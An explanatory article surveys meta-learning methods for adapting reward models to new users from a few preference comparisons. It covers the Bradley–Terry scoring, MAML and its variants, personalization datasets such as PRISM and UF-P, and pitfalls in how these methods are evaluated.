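# Meta-learning and few-shot adaptation of reward models to new users

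## The problem of the new user

A reward model gives an AI system's response a numerical score so that a person doesn't have to judge it. Developers use these scores to train large language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and to pick the best of several candidate responses. Most reward models apply the same standard to everyone. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to build reward models that fit individual users. This is hardest for new users, who were absent from training and supply only a few preferences at test time. The main tool is meta-learning, which means training across many tasks (here, many users) so that adapting to a new one takes little data.

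### Scores from comparisons

The training data consist of comparisons. A comparison is one prompt with two responses and a user's label marking the response they prefer. In the usual design, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, take as their starting point, a language model turns the prompt and a response into a vector, and a final linear layer turns that vector into one number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects scores to choices:

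P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A and B are two responses to the same prompt, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 that A is preferred, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. Training minimizes the log loss, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), summed over all comparisons. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, so training adjusts the model most on the comparisons it gets wrong.

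Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. In an example from *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and the responses to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs of scores put the preferred response first, although the rejected response to the first prompt scores 99 points higher than the preferred response to the second. Comparisons show how a user orders the responses to a prompt, but not how much the user likes one prompt's responses relative to another's.

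### One model for everybody

Developers train a shared reward model on everyone's comparisons together, with no information about who made them. Suppose it has two users, Ana, who always prefers the short answer, and Ben, who always prefers the long one, and each labels 50 comparisons. Let d be the short answer's reward minus the long answer's. The average loss is −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), which is lowest at d = 0. At that point the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, which helps neither user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same case, with one group that likes detail and one that likes concision, to motivate its method.

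Now let Ana label 70 of the 100 comparisons. The minimum moves to σ(d) = 0.7, or d ≈ 0.85. As an estimate of the pooled labels this is exactly right. As a ranking it puts the short answer first every time, which suits Ana always and Ben never, and a language model that chases this score will write short answers for Ben as well. More data from the same mix would only pin down the 0.7 more precisely. (The "larger group" here is whoever supplied more comparisons, which need not be the larger number of people.)

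The benefit of knowing a new user's preferences depends on how much users disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) considers a question on which 51% of users prefer one response and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer fails 49% of users every time, and mixing the answers in proportion fails everyone about half the time. A system that chose its answer based on who was asking could satisfy all of them. If everyone agrees, knowing the user gains nothing, and the paper's analysis indicates that a model that distinguishes between users may then need more training data to reach the same error as one that does not.

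Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when there are many possible responses, a shared Bradley–Terry model ranks them by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to represent any scoring. The Borda count measures how often people prefer a response, but not how much it matters to them. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. To use invented numbers, if the chatbot leaves the grant out, 80% of users might each gain 1 unit of usefulness while the other 20% each lose 10. Average usefulness would fall by 1.2 units, but the shared model would still favor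 leaving the grant out because users prefer that by four to one.

### One model for each person

The opposite policy is to train a separate reward model from scratch for every user, but ten comparisons are far too few for that. Xu and colleagues' experiments represent each response by 4,096 numbers, so even the simplest personal model, with one weight per number, has 4,096 weights to set. Unless the ten comparisons happen to be redundant, some choice of weights perfectly reproduces any of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten labels. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model has found the user's taste, since it would fit just as well if the user had tossed a coin. Scaling the weights up then widens the score gap between preferred and rejected responses and drives the log loss toward zero, so the model overfits and becomes very confident based on very little information. Regularization,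 which penalizes large weights, reduces this confidence but cannot supply the missing information.

Barreto and colleagues tested several ways of adapting reward models to new users, using 500 simulated users who were absent from training and ten comparisons from each. Adapting small neural networks with three or five hidden layers gave poor predictions, which they attributed to too many free parameters. Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary shared model did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Their own model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. It learns 32 features from comparisons labeled with each rater's identity, then fits only 32 coefficients to each new user. Having few parameters to fit was part of the advantage, but the failure of the refitted last layer suggests that the features must also come from training that distinguishes between raters.

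The differences are smaller on data from real people. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on PRISM, a collection of conversations between volunteers and chatbots. Its measure is user-level accuracy, the share of a user's held-out comparisons that the model predicts correctly, averaged over users. For new users, a shared model reached 64.2%. Fitting each person's weights independently lowered accuracy to 63.1%, while meta-learning the starting point for those weights raised it to 64.9%. These gaps are not much larger than the variation between random splits of the users.

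### Learning how to adapt

Meta-learning learns from other users how people's preferences tend to differ, so it needs the new user's ten comparisons only to work out where that person falls within that variation. If every user had either Ana's preferences or Ben's, a single comparison between a short and a long answer would be enough to tell which the new user had.

In this framework each user is a task. The training procedure splits a user's comparisons in two. The support set holds the few comparisons that the model may adapt on, and the query set holds other comparisons from the same user, kept back to measure how well the adapted model predicts. Both terms come from the general literature, which Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, survey. Write Sᵤ and Qᵤ for the two sets of user u, and let h be the adaptation rule, which takes a support set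 and returns a reward model for that user. Everything that users have in common, such as starting weights or the weights of an auxiliary network, goes into ω. Training then solves

minimize over ω: Σᵤ L( h(Sᵤ; ω), Qᵤ )

where L is the log loss of the adapted model on the query set. This is in essence the objective that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Meta-learning in Recommendation Systems*, give for recommender systems, and it leaves h open in the same way.

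In each round of training, the system draws a user, applies h to that user's support set, scores the query comparisons with the resulting model, and changes ω to reduce the query loss. Adapting to one user is the inner loop, and training ω across users is the outer loop. When a new user arrives, ω stays fixed and the system applies h to whatever comparisons that person has given.

The loss has to come from the query set because a rule that only memorized the support labels would score perfectly on the support set. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers train a shared model and later adjust it to a user, can have the same inner step, but it lacks the outer loop that trains the shared model to be easy to adjust.

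However, the objective does not guarantee adaptation. If h returns the same model for every support set, the formula reduces to training a shared reward model, which can already have a fairly low query loss. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), which treats users as tasks for a language model with frozen weights, describes the broader danger as memorization or shortcut solutions that exploit the training users without learning to adapt, and presents its own negative result as an example.

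The outer loop also needs many users. Hospedales and colleagues describe meta-overfitting, in which what the outer loop learns fits the training tasks but fails on new ones, and note that it is common when there are few tasks. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's training error and its error on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never shrinks to zero, no matter how many comparisons each rater gives. With a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is tightest when each comparison comes from a different randomly drawn rater. Meta-learning needs at least two comparisons from each training user, one for support and one for query, so it cannot fully meet that condition.

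### Ways to fill in the rule

Research on reward models has filled in h in four main ways, which differ in what the system must keep for each user.

Gradient-based adaptation starts from shared parameters and takes a few steps of gradient descent on the support set. MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning) learns a starting point from which those few steps work well. The system stores the parameters it has changed. In Cai and colleagues' model, these are two mixing weights per user, one for each of two shared reward functions.

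*In-context conditioning* places the user's labeled comparisons in the model's input, next to the response it is scoring, and leaves the weights unchanged. The system stores the comparisons themselves and has to process them along with the responses it scores.

An *amortized encoder* is a network, trained once across users, that maps any preference history to a user vector in one pass. The reward model takes that vector as an extra input. The system stores the vector, but Poddar and colleagues' version stores a probability distribution over possible vectors instead.

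Some models adapt to a new user during the forward pass, changing a few of their weight matrices by a fixed formula as they process the support set. This avoids the backward pass that gradient descent normally requires. The system then stores the changes. In the 2026 method of Wang and colleagues, the change to each matrix is the product of a vector shared by all users and a vector specific to one user, so the system only has to store the second vector for each user.

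Papers classify these methods inconsistently. Cai and colleagues, and later Xu and colleagues, use "meta-learning" only for the gradient route and classify encoders and in-context methods as "personalized input". Hospedales and colleagues count any model trained to map a support set to a predictor as meta-learning, and call the one-pass kind amortized because the work of adaptation has already been done during training. The wider definition is more helpful here because all four routes can serve as h in the same objective and can fail by the same shortcut.

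### From recommendation to language models

Meta-learning research goes back to 1987, but researchers first applied it to new users in recommender systems. An online shop or film service has almost no information about a first-time visitor, which is called the cold-start problem. Wang and colleagues' 2022 survey covers more than 50 papers and dates deep meta-learning for recommendation from 2017. MeLU, an early example published by Hoyeop Lee and colleagues in 2019, applies MAML with each user as a task. Later methods took other approaches. *Task-adaptive Neural Process for User Cold-Start Recommendation* (2021), for example, uses a neural process, a network that maps a set of examples directly to a prediction function.

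Work in robotics connected meta-learning to learning from comparisons. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) used MAML to pre-train a reward model on comparisons of robot movements from ten simulated tasks, then adapted it to six new ones. They generally matched earlier results with a twentieth of the labels. However, the tasks involved actions such as opening a door or closing a window, and the labels in this benchmark came from a known reward function. The experiment shows that a reward model can adapt quickly to a new goal, but not whether differences between people have enough common structure for the same method to work.

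Language-model researchers began studying that question in 2023. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) trained a separate network to predict a group's preferences from a few examples in its input. They split each training group's data into "context" and "target" points, equivalent to support and query sets. They tested the method mostly on survey answers from 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries, and also on individuals. In 2024, Poddar and colleagues instead used encoders over a single user's comparisons. Cai and colleagues applied MAML to reward models for language in January 2026, and Wang and colleagues' forward-pass method followed in September. In October, Xu and colleagues addressed the shortage of labels by supplementing each user's few comparisons with a large pool of unlabeled responses, for which the model guesses what that user would say.

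## Multi-user preference data and how adaptation is tested

To test how well a reward model adapts to new users, researchers need comparisons that are linked to the person who made them, with several from each person and enough people to hold some out of training. The people also have to disagree, because a shared model can learn whatever everyone agrees on. Few datasets of real preferences meet all these conditions, so much of the evidence comes from simulated users.

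### Comparisons from real people

PRISM comes from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Each started five or six conversations with various language models, often about values or controversial subjects. They rated the responses on a scale up to 100, so researchers have to derive comparisons from the ratings. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) pair every response in a turn with every other, which turns four ratings into six comparisons, and drop pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) points out that some raters keep their ratings within a narrow band while others spread them out. A fixed cutoff will therefore discard more comparisons from the first group, however firm their preferences are.

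The Reddit TL;DR data consist of posts, each with two candidate summaries and an annotator's choice between them. Cai and colleagues treat the annotators as users and keep those with at least 50 labels. This leaves very few people but thousands of comparisons from each.

On Chatbot Arena, people write their own prompts and choose between the answers of two unnamed models. The dataset has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 per user. Ryan and colleagues filtered it, along with PRISM, to build the benchmark PersonalRewardBench. They kept users with at least five comparisons, had GPT-4o-mini select prompts on which preferences might differ, and kept only comparisons on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. About 1% of the Arena users remained. The last filter removes comparisons in which one answer is obviously better. But judges may also disagree because two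 answers are about equally good, and a user's choice between those could be nearly random. Scores on PersonalRewardBench are therefore not comparable with scores on unfiltered PRISM.

| Version of the data | Users | Data per user |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Raj | 1,391 | 19 comparisons on average |
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues | 1,287 | about 6 conversations |
| PRISM, Ryan and colleagues | 723 | median of 22 comparisons |
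| Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues | 131 | median of 7 comparisons |
| Reddit TL;DR, Cai and colleagues | 40 | about 3,750 comparisons |

PRISM and Arena users chose their own prompts, which makes the data realistic but complicates the comparison with a shared model. A user's prompts may be correlated with their preferences, and a shared model also takes the prompt as input, so it may have some information about the user.

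### Simulated users

A simulated user is a rule for labeling pairs of responses. The simplest dataset in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) is called Pets. It has one prompt, which asks the model to talk about a pet, and two types of user. Both types like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. As with Ana and Ben, one comparison is enough to tell the types apart, because a choice between a dog and a cat supplies the one bit of information needed.

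UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 apply the same idea to a wide range of prompts. They draw on UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 scored separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. In UF-P-2, one type of user always prefers the more helpful response and the other always prefers the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds a type for each of the remaining two criteria. A comparison has only two outcomes, so telling all four types apart takes at least two comparisons. Comparisons on which all the types agree don't help identify the user.

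Kim and Kim count every sample as a separate user, so their UF-P-2 training set has 55,636 nominal users but only two sets of tastes. The test users have the same tastes as the training users, which is also true of the version Wang and colleagues use. A model can therefore do well on these "new" users by recognizing which of the two or four familiar types they belong to, without learning anything that would help with a user with different tastes.

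PersonalLLM is more demanding because a new user can differ from everyone in training. Each user is a different weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, and the mixture's scores decide every choice, so tastes vary continuously. Wang and colleagues train on 100 such users and add 20 new ones at test time. But ten weights still describe each user completely, and nobody knows whether real tastes are that simple. The dataset may also suit methods like Cai and colleagues' model better than others, because that model represents a user as a weighted mixture of shared reward functions and the labels were produced by a rule of the same form.

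### Why a shared model scores 50% or 62% on UF-P-2

Two papers from 2026 report different accuracies on UF-P-2 for a model with no information about the user. Kim and Kim (March) report about 62% for a shared reward model, while Wang and colleagues (September) report about 50%. Their base models differ in size (3 and 8 billion parameters for Kim and Kim, 0.5 and 1 billion for Wang and colleagues), but the more likely reason for the gap is that the papers use different comparisons. Wang and colleagues seem to have kept only contested comparisons, on which the two types of user choose differently. Kim and Kim seem to have also kept those on which the two types agree.

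The dataset sizes suggest that Kim and Kim did not filter their version of UF-P-2 for disagreement. The original 2024 version excluded every pair of responses on which the two user types agreed or either had no preference, which left about 4,000 comparisons per type. Wang and colleagues' training and test sets total 4,174 comparisons per type, while Kim and Kim's total 30,839. Kim and Kim's UF-P-4 also has exactly 30,839 per type. A filter for disagreement would be unlikely to leave the same number in both datasets, since adding two more types creates new disagreements.

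The scores are also consistent with every contested comparison appearing once with each type's label. A shared model must then get one of the two right and the other wrong, so its accuracy is 50% whatever its size or training. Wang and colleagues' two shared models scored 49.88% and 49.92% on 832 test samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points over three training runs. Random guessing on 832 unrelated comparisons would give a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

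When comparisons on which both types agree stay in the data, a shared model can score above 50% by learning what both types like. If half the comparisons were contested and the model got 75% of the others right, it would score 62.5% overall. This explanation fits the counts and scores but is inferred from them, since neither paper describes filtering comparisons by agreement.

On contested comparisons, a model can score above 50% only by using information about the user. On the fuller set, which also includes uncontested comparisons, it can improve by judging general quality better. Adaptation is also harder on the fuller set, because the uncontested comparisons in a user's support set do not help identify the user's type. If half the comparisons were contested, four drawn at random would all be uninformative one time in 16.

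### A test, step by step

Cai and colleagues' procedure for real users shows the main steps:

1. Divide the users at random into two equal groups, training users and new users.
2. Divide each person's data in half, one half for learning and one for testing.
3. Train the shared parts of the model on the training users' learning halves. Within each of these, 10% of the data serves as the support set and 90% as the query set.
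4. Freeze the shared parts and adapt to each new user on that person's learning half.
5. Predict the choices in the new users' test halves and compute user-level accuracy.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with 20 different random divisions of the users, and report the mean and standard deviation.

The TL;DR experiments limit the learning data to 100 or 150 comparisons for each training user and 50 for each new user. With 100 comparisons per training user, the model is trained to adapt to 10 comparisons at a time, then adapts to 50 at test time.

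User-level accuracy is the average of each person's accuracy, so everyone counts equally. Wang and colleagues instead report the share of all test comparisons that the model predicts correctly, which gives more weight to users with more comparisons. If a model gets 80% of one person's 90 comparisons right and 40% of another's 10, its accuracy is 76% over all comparisons but 60% at user level.

The precision of measured accuracy depends on both the number of users and the number of comparisons per user. If a PRISM user has ten test comparisons and the model's true accuracy is 64%, that user's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 15 points. Averaging over about 640 new users reduces this to about 0.6 points, in line with the standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.2 points that Cai and colleagues report for new users on PRISM. On TL;DR, nearly 1,900 test comparisons per person make each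 individual figure accurate to about one point, but each split has only 20 new users. Repeating the split averages out the effect of which annotators are treated as new, but the results could still differ with 40 other annotators.

Accuracy on comparisons, however precisely measured, depends only on the order of a reward model's scores. Raj's method fits a slope and an offset that convert a shared model's scores into each rater's ratings, and pulls these estimates toward the population average when a rater has given little data. On PRISM, this reduced the error in predicting ratings by 8.58% relative to using one slope and offset for everybody. Accuracy on comparisons stayed at 68.34%, because multiplying scores by a positive number and adding a constant never changes their order. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores, so two reward models with equal accuracy can have different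 effects on the language model they train. Raj cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues that found rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.31 between reward models' accuracy on personal preferences and the accuracy of the language models that used them.

### Leaks

Some test designs let a model score well without adapting to anyone new. The clearest example is a test set that includes users from training. Half of Wang and colleagues' 2,000 PersonalLLM test samples come from the 100 training users, and the paper reports accuracy on all 2,000 together. A combined score of 61% could mean 61% on both groups, or 66% on training users and 56% on new ones.

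Asking every user the same questions creates a subtler leak. Wang and colleagues set aside a pool of 100 comparisons in each dataset and draw every user's four support comparisons from it. Kim and Kim use a survey of only 16 comparisons for UF-P. With so few comparisons, a model can memorize during training that people who choose the first response to question 12 belong to the honesty type, without learning that the first response is more honest. This setup is realistic if a service plans to give every newcomer the same questionnaire, but what the model learns may not carry over to comparisons from a user's own conversations. Wang and colleagues' test does require some generalization, since the UF-P prompts on which they score the model do not appear in training.

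Comparisons from PRISM can also overlap within one person's data. Suppose someone rates three responses to a prompt 80, 60 and 40. If the support set shows that the first beat the second and the second beat the third, the model can infer that the first beat the third without knowing anything about the person's taste. Keeping each conversation entirely in the support set or entirely in the query set prevents this.

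Prompts can also leak between users. If the training data includes other users' choices between the same two responses used in testing, the model may memorize which response was more popular. This would raise the scores of both shared and adapted models, and could make them seem better at handling unfamiliar prompts than they are. Splitting the data by user prevents this only if researchers also separate the prompts.

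Leaks can also favor the shared model. Ryan and colleagues trained their shared model on everything except the test users' target comparisons, so it had already learned from those users' other choices. This makes the gain from adaptation look smaller than it would for a service whose shared model had no data from the new user. Raj's split avoids this by training the shared model on 1,113 PRISM participants and testing it on 278 others. Ryan and colleagues do keep a separate group of users for validation, so researchers can choose settings without looking at the test users.

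### How consistently people choose

No model can predict people perfectly if they sometimes change their minds when they see the same two responses again. A retest, in which people repeat earlier comparisons, would show roughly where the ceiling lies. Let a be the share of comparisons on which a person makes the same choice both times. Suppose that on every comparison the person has a favored response and picks it with probability p, independently each time. Then a = p² + (1 − p)². The best possible model always predicts the favored response and is right with probability

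p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If people repeat 80% of their choices and are equally uncertain about every comparison, the ceiling on accuracy is about 89%. The ceiling is lower if their uncertainty is uneven. Someone who is certain about 60% of comparisons and tosses a coin on the other 40% would also repeat 80% of their choices, but the best model could predict only 80% of them. Every other pattern of uncertainty falls between these two cases, so a retest rate of 80% would put the ceiling between 80% and 89%.

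The PRISM and TL;DR scores discussed here measure predictions against a single choice per comparison, with no measure of how often users would repeat that choice. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between 65% and 100% on PRISM a better model could close. Raj describes one improvement as about half the size of "within-user re-rating noise", but that figure is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements, and does not involve anyone rating the same response twice.

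Inconsistent users are also harder to adapt to, since one or two of a new user's ten comparisons may contradict their actual preferences. Simulated users are normally consistent, but Kim and Kim introduced inconsistency by reversing 25% of the labels in a version of UF-P-4. Random reversals only roughly imitate people, who are presumably least consistent when they like two responses almost equally.

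### A benchmark with one question per person

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) measures something different from the similarly named PersonalRewardBench. Its questions come from LaMP-QA, which includes each asker's history and a rubric of what that person wants from the answer. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred answer that followed the rubric and a rejected answer that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5. For meeting the rubric, the preferred answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across three subject areas, and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. Scores for general quality were much closer, although the preferred answers still led by 0.4 to 0.67 points on helpfulness.

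The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, picked the preferred answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. But the standard test gives models only the question and the two answers, and nothing about the user, so these scores do not measure adaptation. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to overlap between personal rubrics and general preferences. The difference in helpfulness may also contribute, and so may the fact that the top-scoring model wrote the answers.

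Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts better than earlier ones how well reward models guide a language model's output. This makes it useful for testing whether ordinary reward models overlook individual needs. It is less suited to testing few-shot adaptation, because each user has only one question, which leaves no other comparisons from that person to use as a support set. Ma and colleagues had to modify methods that learn from several comparisons per user before they could run them.

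## Gradient-based meta-learning of a starting point

A few gradient steps on a new user's support set leave the parameters near values that already work for other people. This limits overfitting but makes the result depend heavily on the starting point. MAML trains the starting point itself, using a loss that measures how well the model predicts each training user's choices after the steps rather than before them.

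### The inner step and the outer step

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML and tested it on regression, image recognition and simulated robots. The same two formulas work for reward models. Let θ be the shared starting parameters, and let L(θ, S) be the log loss of the model with parameters θ on a set of comparisons S. The inner step adapts the model to user u's support set Sᵤ, with step size α:

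θᵤ = θ − α ∇L(θ, Sᵤ)

The outer step then improves the starting point for a batch of users, using their query sets Qᵤ and a separate step size β:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵤ L(θᵤ, Qᵤ)

The outer step updates the starting point θ, so it uses the gradient of the outer loss with respect to θ, even though that loss depends on the adapted parameters θᵤ. The inner step can be repeated if one is not enough.

The outer gradient therefore has to pass through the inner step. Changing θ affects θᵤ in two ways: the step begins somewhere else, and the support gradient has a different value there. The chain rule combines the two effects:

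gradient for the starting point = (I − αH) × gradient of the query loss at θᵤ

I is the identity matrix, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at θ. For a model with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries. There is no need to write out H, because the calculation uses only its product with one vector, which standard software can compute with an extra backward pass.

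Meta-learning a starting point differs from fine-tuning an ordinary shared model. Suppose Ana always prefers the short answer and Ben always prefers the long one. Let the reward be w × s × brevity, where brevity is 1 for the short answer and 0 for the long one. The inner step adapts w, and only the outer step can change the scale s. A shared model trained on equal numbers of their comparisons settles at w = 0, where neither brevity nor s affects the score, so training does nothing to preserve a brevity feature.

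MAML can also start from w = 0. With a step size of 0.5, one comparison from Ana moves w to 0.25s, which gives the short answer a lead of 0.25s². The model then gives her next choice a probability of 0.56 if s is 1, and 0.90 if s is 3. One comparison from Ben has the same effect in the opposite direction. The outer step therefore increases s, and the model keeps a feature that is useless on average but valuable once it has a comparison from the user. If people were less consistent, a large s would cause confident mistakes, and the outer step would lead to a smaller value. MAML thus learns how far a single comparison should move the model, as well as where to start.

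Finn and colleagues showed a similar effect with sine waves. Each task was to learn a wave with its own height and phase from a few points. They trained one network on all the waves and then fine-tuned it on points from a new wave. It could not fit the new wave, because the training waves had different outputs for the same input. A network trained with MAML could fit a new wave from five points, and when all the points came from one half of the curve, it could still infer the other half.

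### A worked example

Suppose a reward model scores a response on two features, brevity and formality, as w·φ = w₁ × brevity + w₂ × formality. The starting weights are (0.5, 0.5), so the model initially favors brief, formal responses. A new user gives three comparisons. For each one, the table shows the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, the resulting difference in score under the starting weights, and the probability the model gives to the user's choice.

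| Feature difference | Lead | Probability p | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, −1) | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

With the log loss, each comparison pulls the weights in the direction of its feature difference, with a strength of 1 − p. The second comparison pulls hardest because the starting weights get it wrong. The total pull is

0.50 × (1, −1) + 0.56 × (0.5, −1) + 0.38 × (1, 0) ≈ (1.16, −1.06)

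A step size of 0.5 on the summed loss adds half of this to the starting weights, which gives w ≈ (1.08, −0.03). The weight on brevity is now about twice its original value, and the weight on formality is close to zero.

A held-out comparison from the same user has a feature difference of (0.3, −0.5). With the starting weights, the preferred response scores 0.10 lower than the other, so the model predicts the wrong choice. After the gradient step, it scores 0.34 higher, and the model gives the user's choice a probability of 0.58.

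During training, this held-out comparison would belong to the query set and contribute to the outer step. Its pull at the adapted weights is 0.42 × (0.3, −0.5), or about (0.12, −0.21). Multiplying by I − αH changes this to about (0.05, −0.13), which turns the direction by only 10 degrees but shrinks the pull by about 40%. The pull shrinks because the user's own comparisons partly make up for a poor start, so moving the start changes the adapted weights less than moving them directly would. Adding up these pulls over many users cancels changes that would help one person as much as they hurt another.

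### Dropping the second derivatives

First-order MAML leaves out H and applies the unchanged query gradient to the starting point. In the example above, it would use (0.12, −0.21) instead of (0.05, −0.13). It still takes the inner step and computes the query gradient at the adapted parameters.

Finn and colleagues compared the full and first-order versions on MiniImagenet, where each task is to tell five unfamiliar kinds of object apart. With one labeled image of each kind, the first-order version reached 48.1% accuracy and the full version 48.7%. With five images of each, both reached about 63.1%. The differences are well within the margins of error, and the first-order version sped up the network computation by roughly 33%. Conventional training followed by fine-tuning reached only 28.9% with one image of each kind and 49.8% with five.

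They concluded that most of MAML's benefit comes from measuring the query gradient after adaptation, not from the second derivatives. In Ana's case, for example, w is positive after her first comparison, and at that value a larger s improves the prediction of her next choice. The first-order version detects this, whereas a shared model at w = 0 cannot. Finn and colleagues suggested that second derivatives may also be small because their networks are nearly linear over short distances. This explanation applies only partly to reward models, since the log loss is curved even when the reward is linear, as in the worked example.

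### Adapting only the last layer

In a neural network that classifies images, the earlier layers compute features and the last layer converts them into an answer. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, investigated which layers the inner step has to change. They trained networks with MAML on the same kind of image task, then let only the last layer adapt at test time. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. Even when every layer could adapt, the features hardly changed.

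ANIL, short for "almost no inner loop", removes the inner step from the earlier layers during training as well. The outer step still trains every layer. ANIL scored 46.7% with one example and 61.5% with five, and it matched or beat MAML on a handwriting dataset and three simulated control problems. Its training iterations ran 1.7 times faster than MAML's on average, and its test-time iterations ran 4.1 times faster.

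How the features are trained still matters. Raghu and colleagues compared features from several sources by classifying each new image according to its similarity to the labeled examples, without a last layer. With one example per class, features from MAML gave 48.4% accuracy and features from an ordinary classifier gave 39.7%. A network trained on all the tasks at once with a shared last layer gave 26.5%, worse than the 32.9% from random, untrained features.

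Barreto and colleagues gained nothing by refitting the last layer of an ordinary shared reward model, which supports the same conclusion. But the image tasks exaggerate the problem. They assign classes to outputs arbitrarily, so the first output may mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next, and no single last layer can suit both. In a reward model, a higher score always means a better response, and people often agree on which responses are better. A shared last layer is therefore a sensible starting point, and ordinary training produces features that are useful for everyone, if not the ones that best distinguish between users.

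There is also evidence for adapting the earlier layers. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, which, unlike ANIL, freezes the last layer in the inner loop, so the features have to change. BOIL outperformed both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks came from a different domain than the training tasks. Reusing features works when the new task needs the same features as the training tasks. For reward models, this suggests that last-layer adaptation suits users whose tastes combine familiar qualities in new proportions, but may fail for users who care about a quality the features don't represent.

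### First use with comparisons

In 2022, Hejna and Sadigh ran an early test of MAML on comparisons in robotics. Their reward model scores each moment of a robot's movement. To compare two short clips, they added up the rewards in each and applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. For their main benchmark, they created 25 variations of each of the ten training tasks and sampled 6,000 comparisons for each variation, or 1.5 million in total. They labeled these automatically using the simulator's known reward functions. The method therefore saves labels on a new task by using a very large number of automatic labels beforehand.

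Hejna and Sadigh collected preference labels in rounds while the robot practiced a new task. After each round, they reset the reward model to its meta-learned starting point and adapted it again on all the comparisons collected so far. This worked better than starting from that point once and then continuing to train. A service that followed the same procedure would have to store each user's comparisons as well as the adapted parameters.

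Earlier work had used up to 50,000 simulated labels for some of these robot tasks, so a twentyfold reduction could still leave 2,500. That is far more than the handful of comparisons a new chatbot user would give.

Some simpler tasks needed so few labels that people could supply them. In one trial, four users familiar with robot learning each trained a simulated arm to reach a target, giving 48 preferences for each training run. All four got better results with the meta-learned reward model than with PEBBLE, an earlier method that uses no data from other tasks. Results began to decline when fewer than 75% of a user's labels agreed with the simulator's reward function. Disagreement with the simulator counted as error because the task had a known correct answer. It is harder to tell a mistake from an unusual preference when learning someone's taste, which has no correct answer to check against.

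The starting point could also hinder adaptation. An expert user trained robots on four tasks, including closing a door. With PEBBLE, the robot made some progress by slamming its arm into the door. The meta-learned reward model encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, as in its pre-training tasks, and Hejna and Sadigh suggest that pre-training had constrained the model too much. They also expect learning a reward function from scratch to work better than adapting one when the new task is very different from the pre-training tasks.

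### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai and colleagues' method for language models, Meta Reward Modeling, adapts much less than Hejna and Sadigh's. It first passes each prompt and response through Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model with eight billion parameters, and takes the 4,096 numbers that represent the response just before the final score. Skywork-Reward's own parameters stay frozen. Two base reward functions, φ₁ and φ₂, which all users share, each convert these numbers into one score, and user u's reward is a weighted sum:

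rᵤ = wᵤ₁φ₁ + wᵤ₂φ₂

The example in Cai and colleagues' published code uses base functions with no constant term, so the trained part of the model has only about 8,200 parameters: 4,096 for each of the two base functions, plus the two starting weights.

Training follows the MAML pattern, with one inner step on each training user's two weights. The outer step then updates the starting weights and the base functions, using two users at a time and giving more influence to users with a high query loss. For a new user, only the two weights change, while the base functions stay fixed.

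The support set is 10% of a training user's learning data. If a PRISM user has about 20 comparisons, the learning half contains about ten, and the support set contains one. A small support set leaves more data for measuring the query loss, but it means the system is trained to adapt to about one comparison, when it can use about ten from a new user at test time.

Cai and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time and measured accuracy on new PRISM users over 20 random splits.

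| Version | User-level accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 64.9% | 0.4 |
| No extra emphasis on hard users | 64.5% | 0.6 |
| One network in place of base functions | 63.8% | 0.6 |
| No meta-learning | 63.1% | 0.8 |

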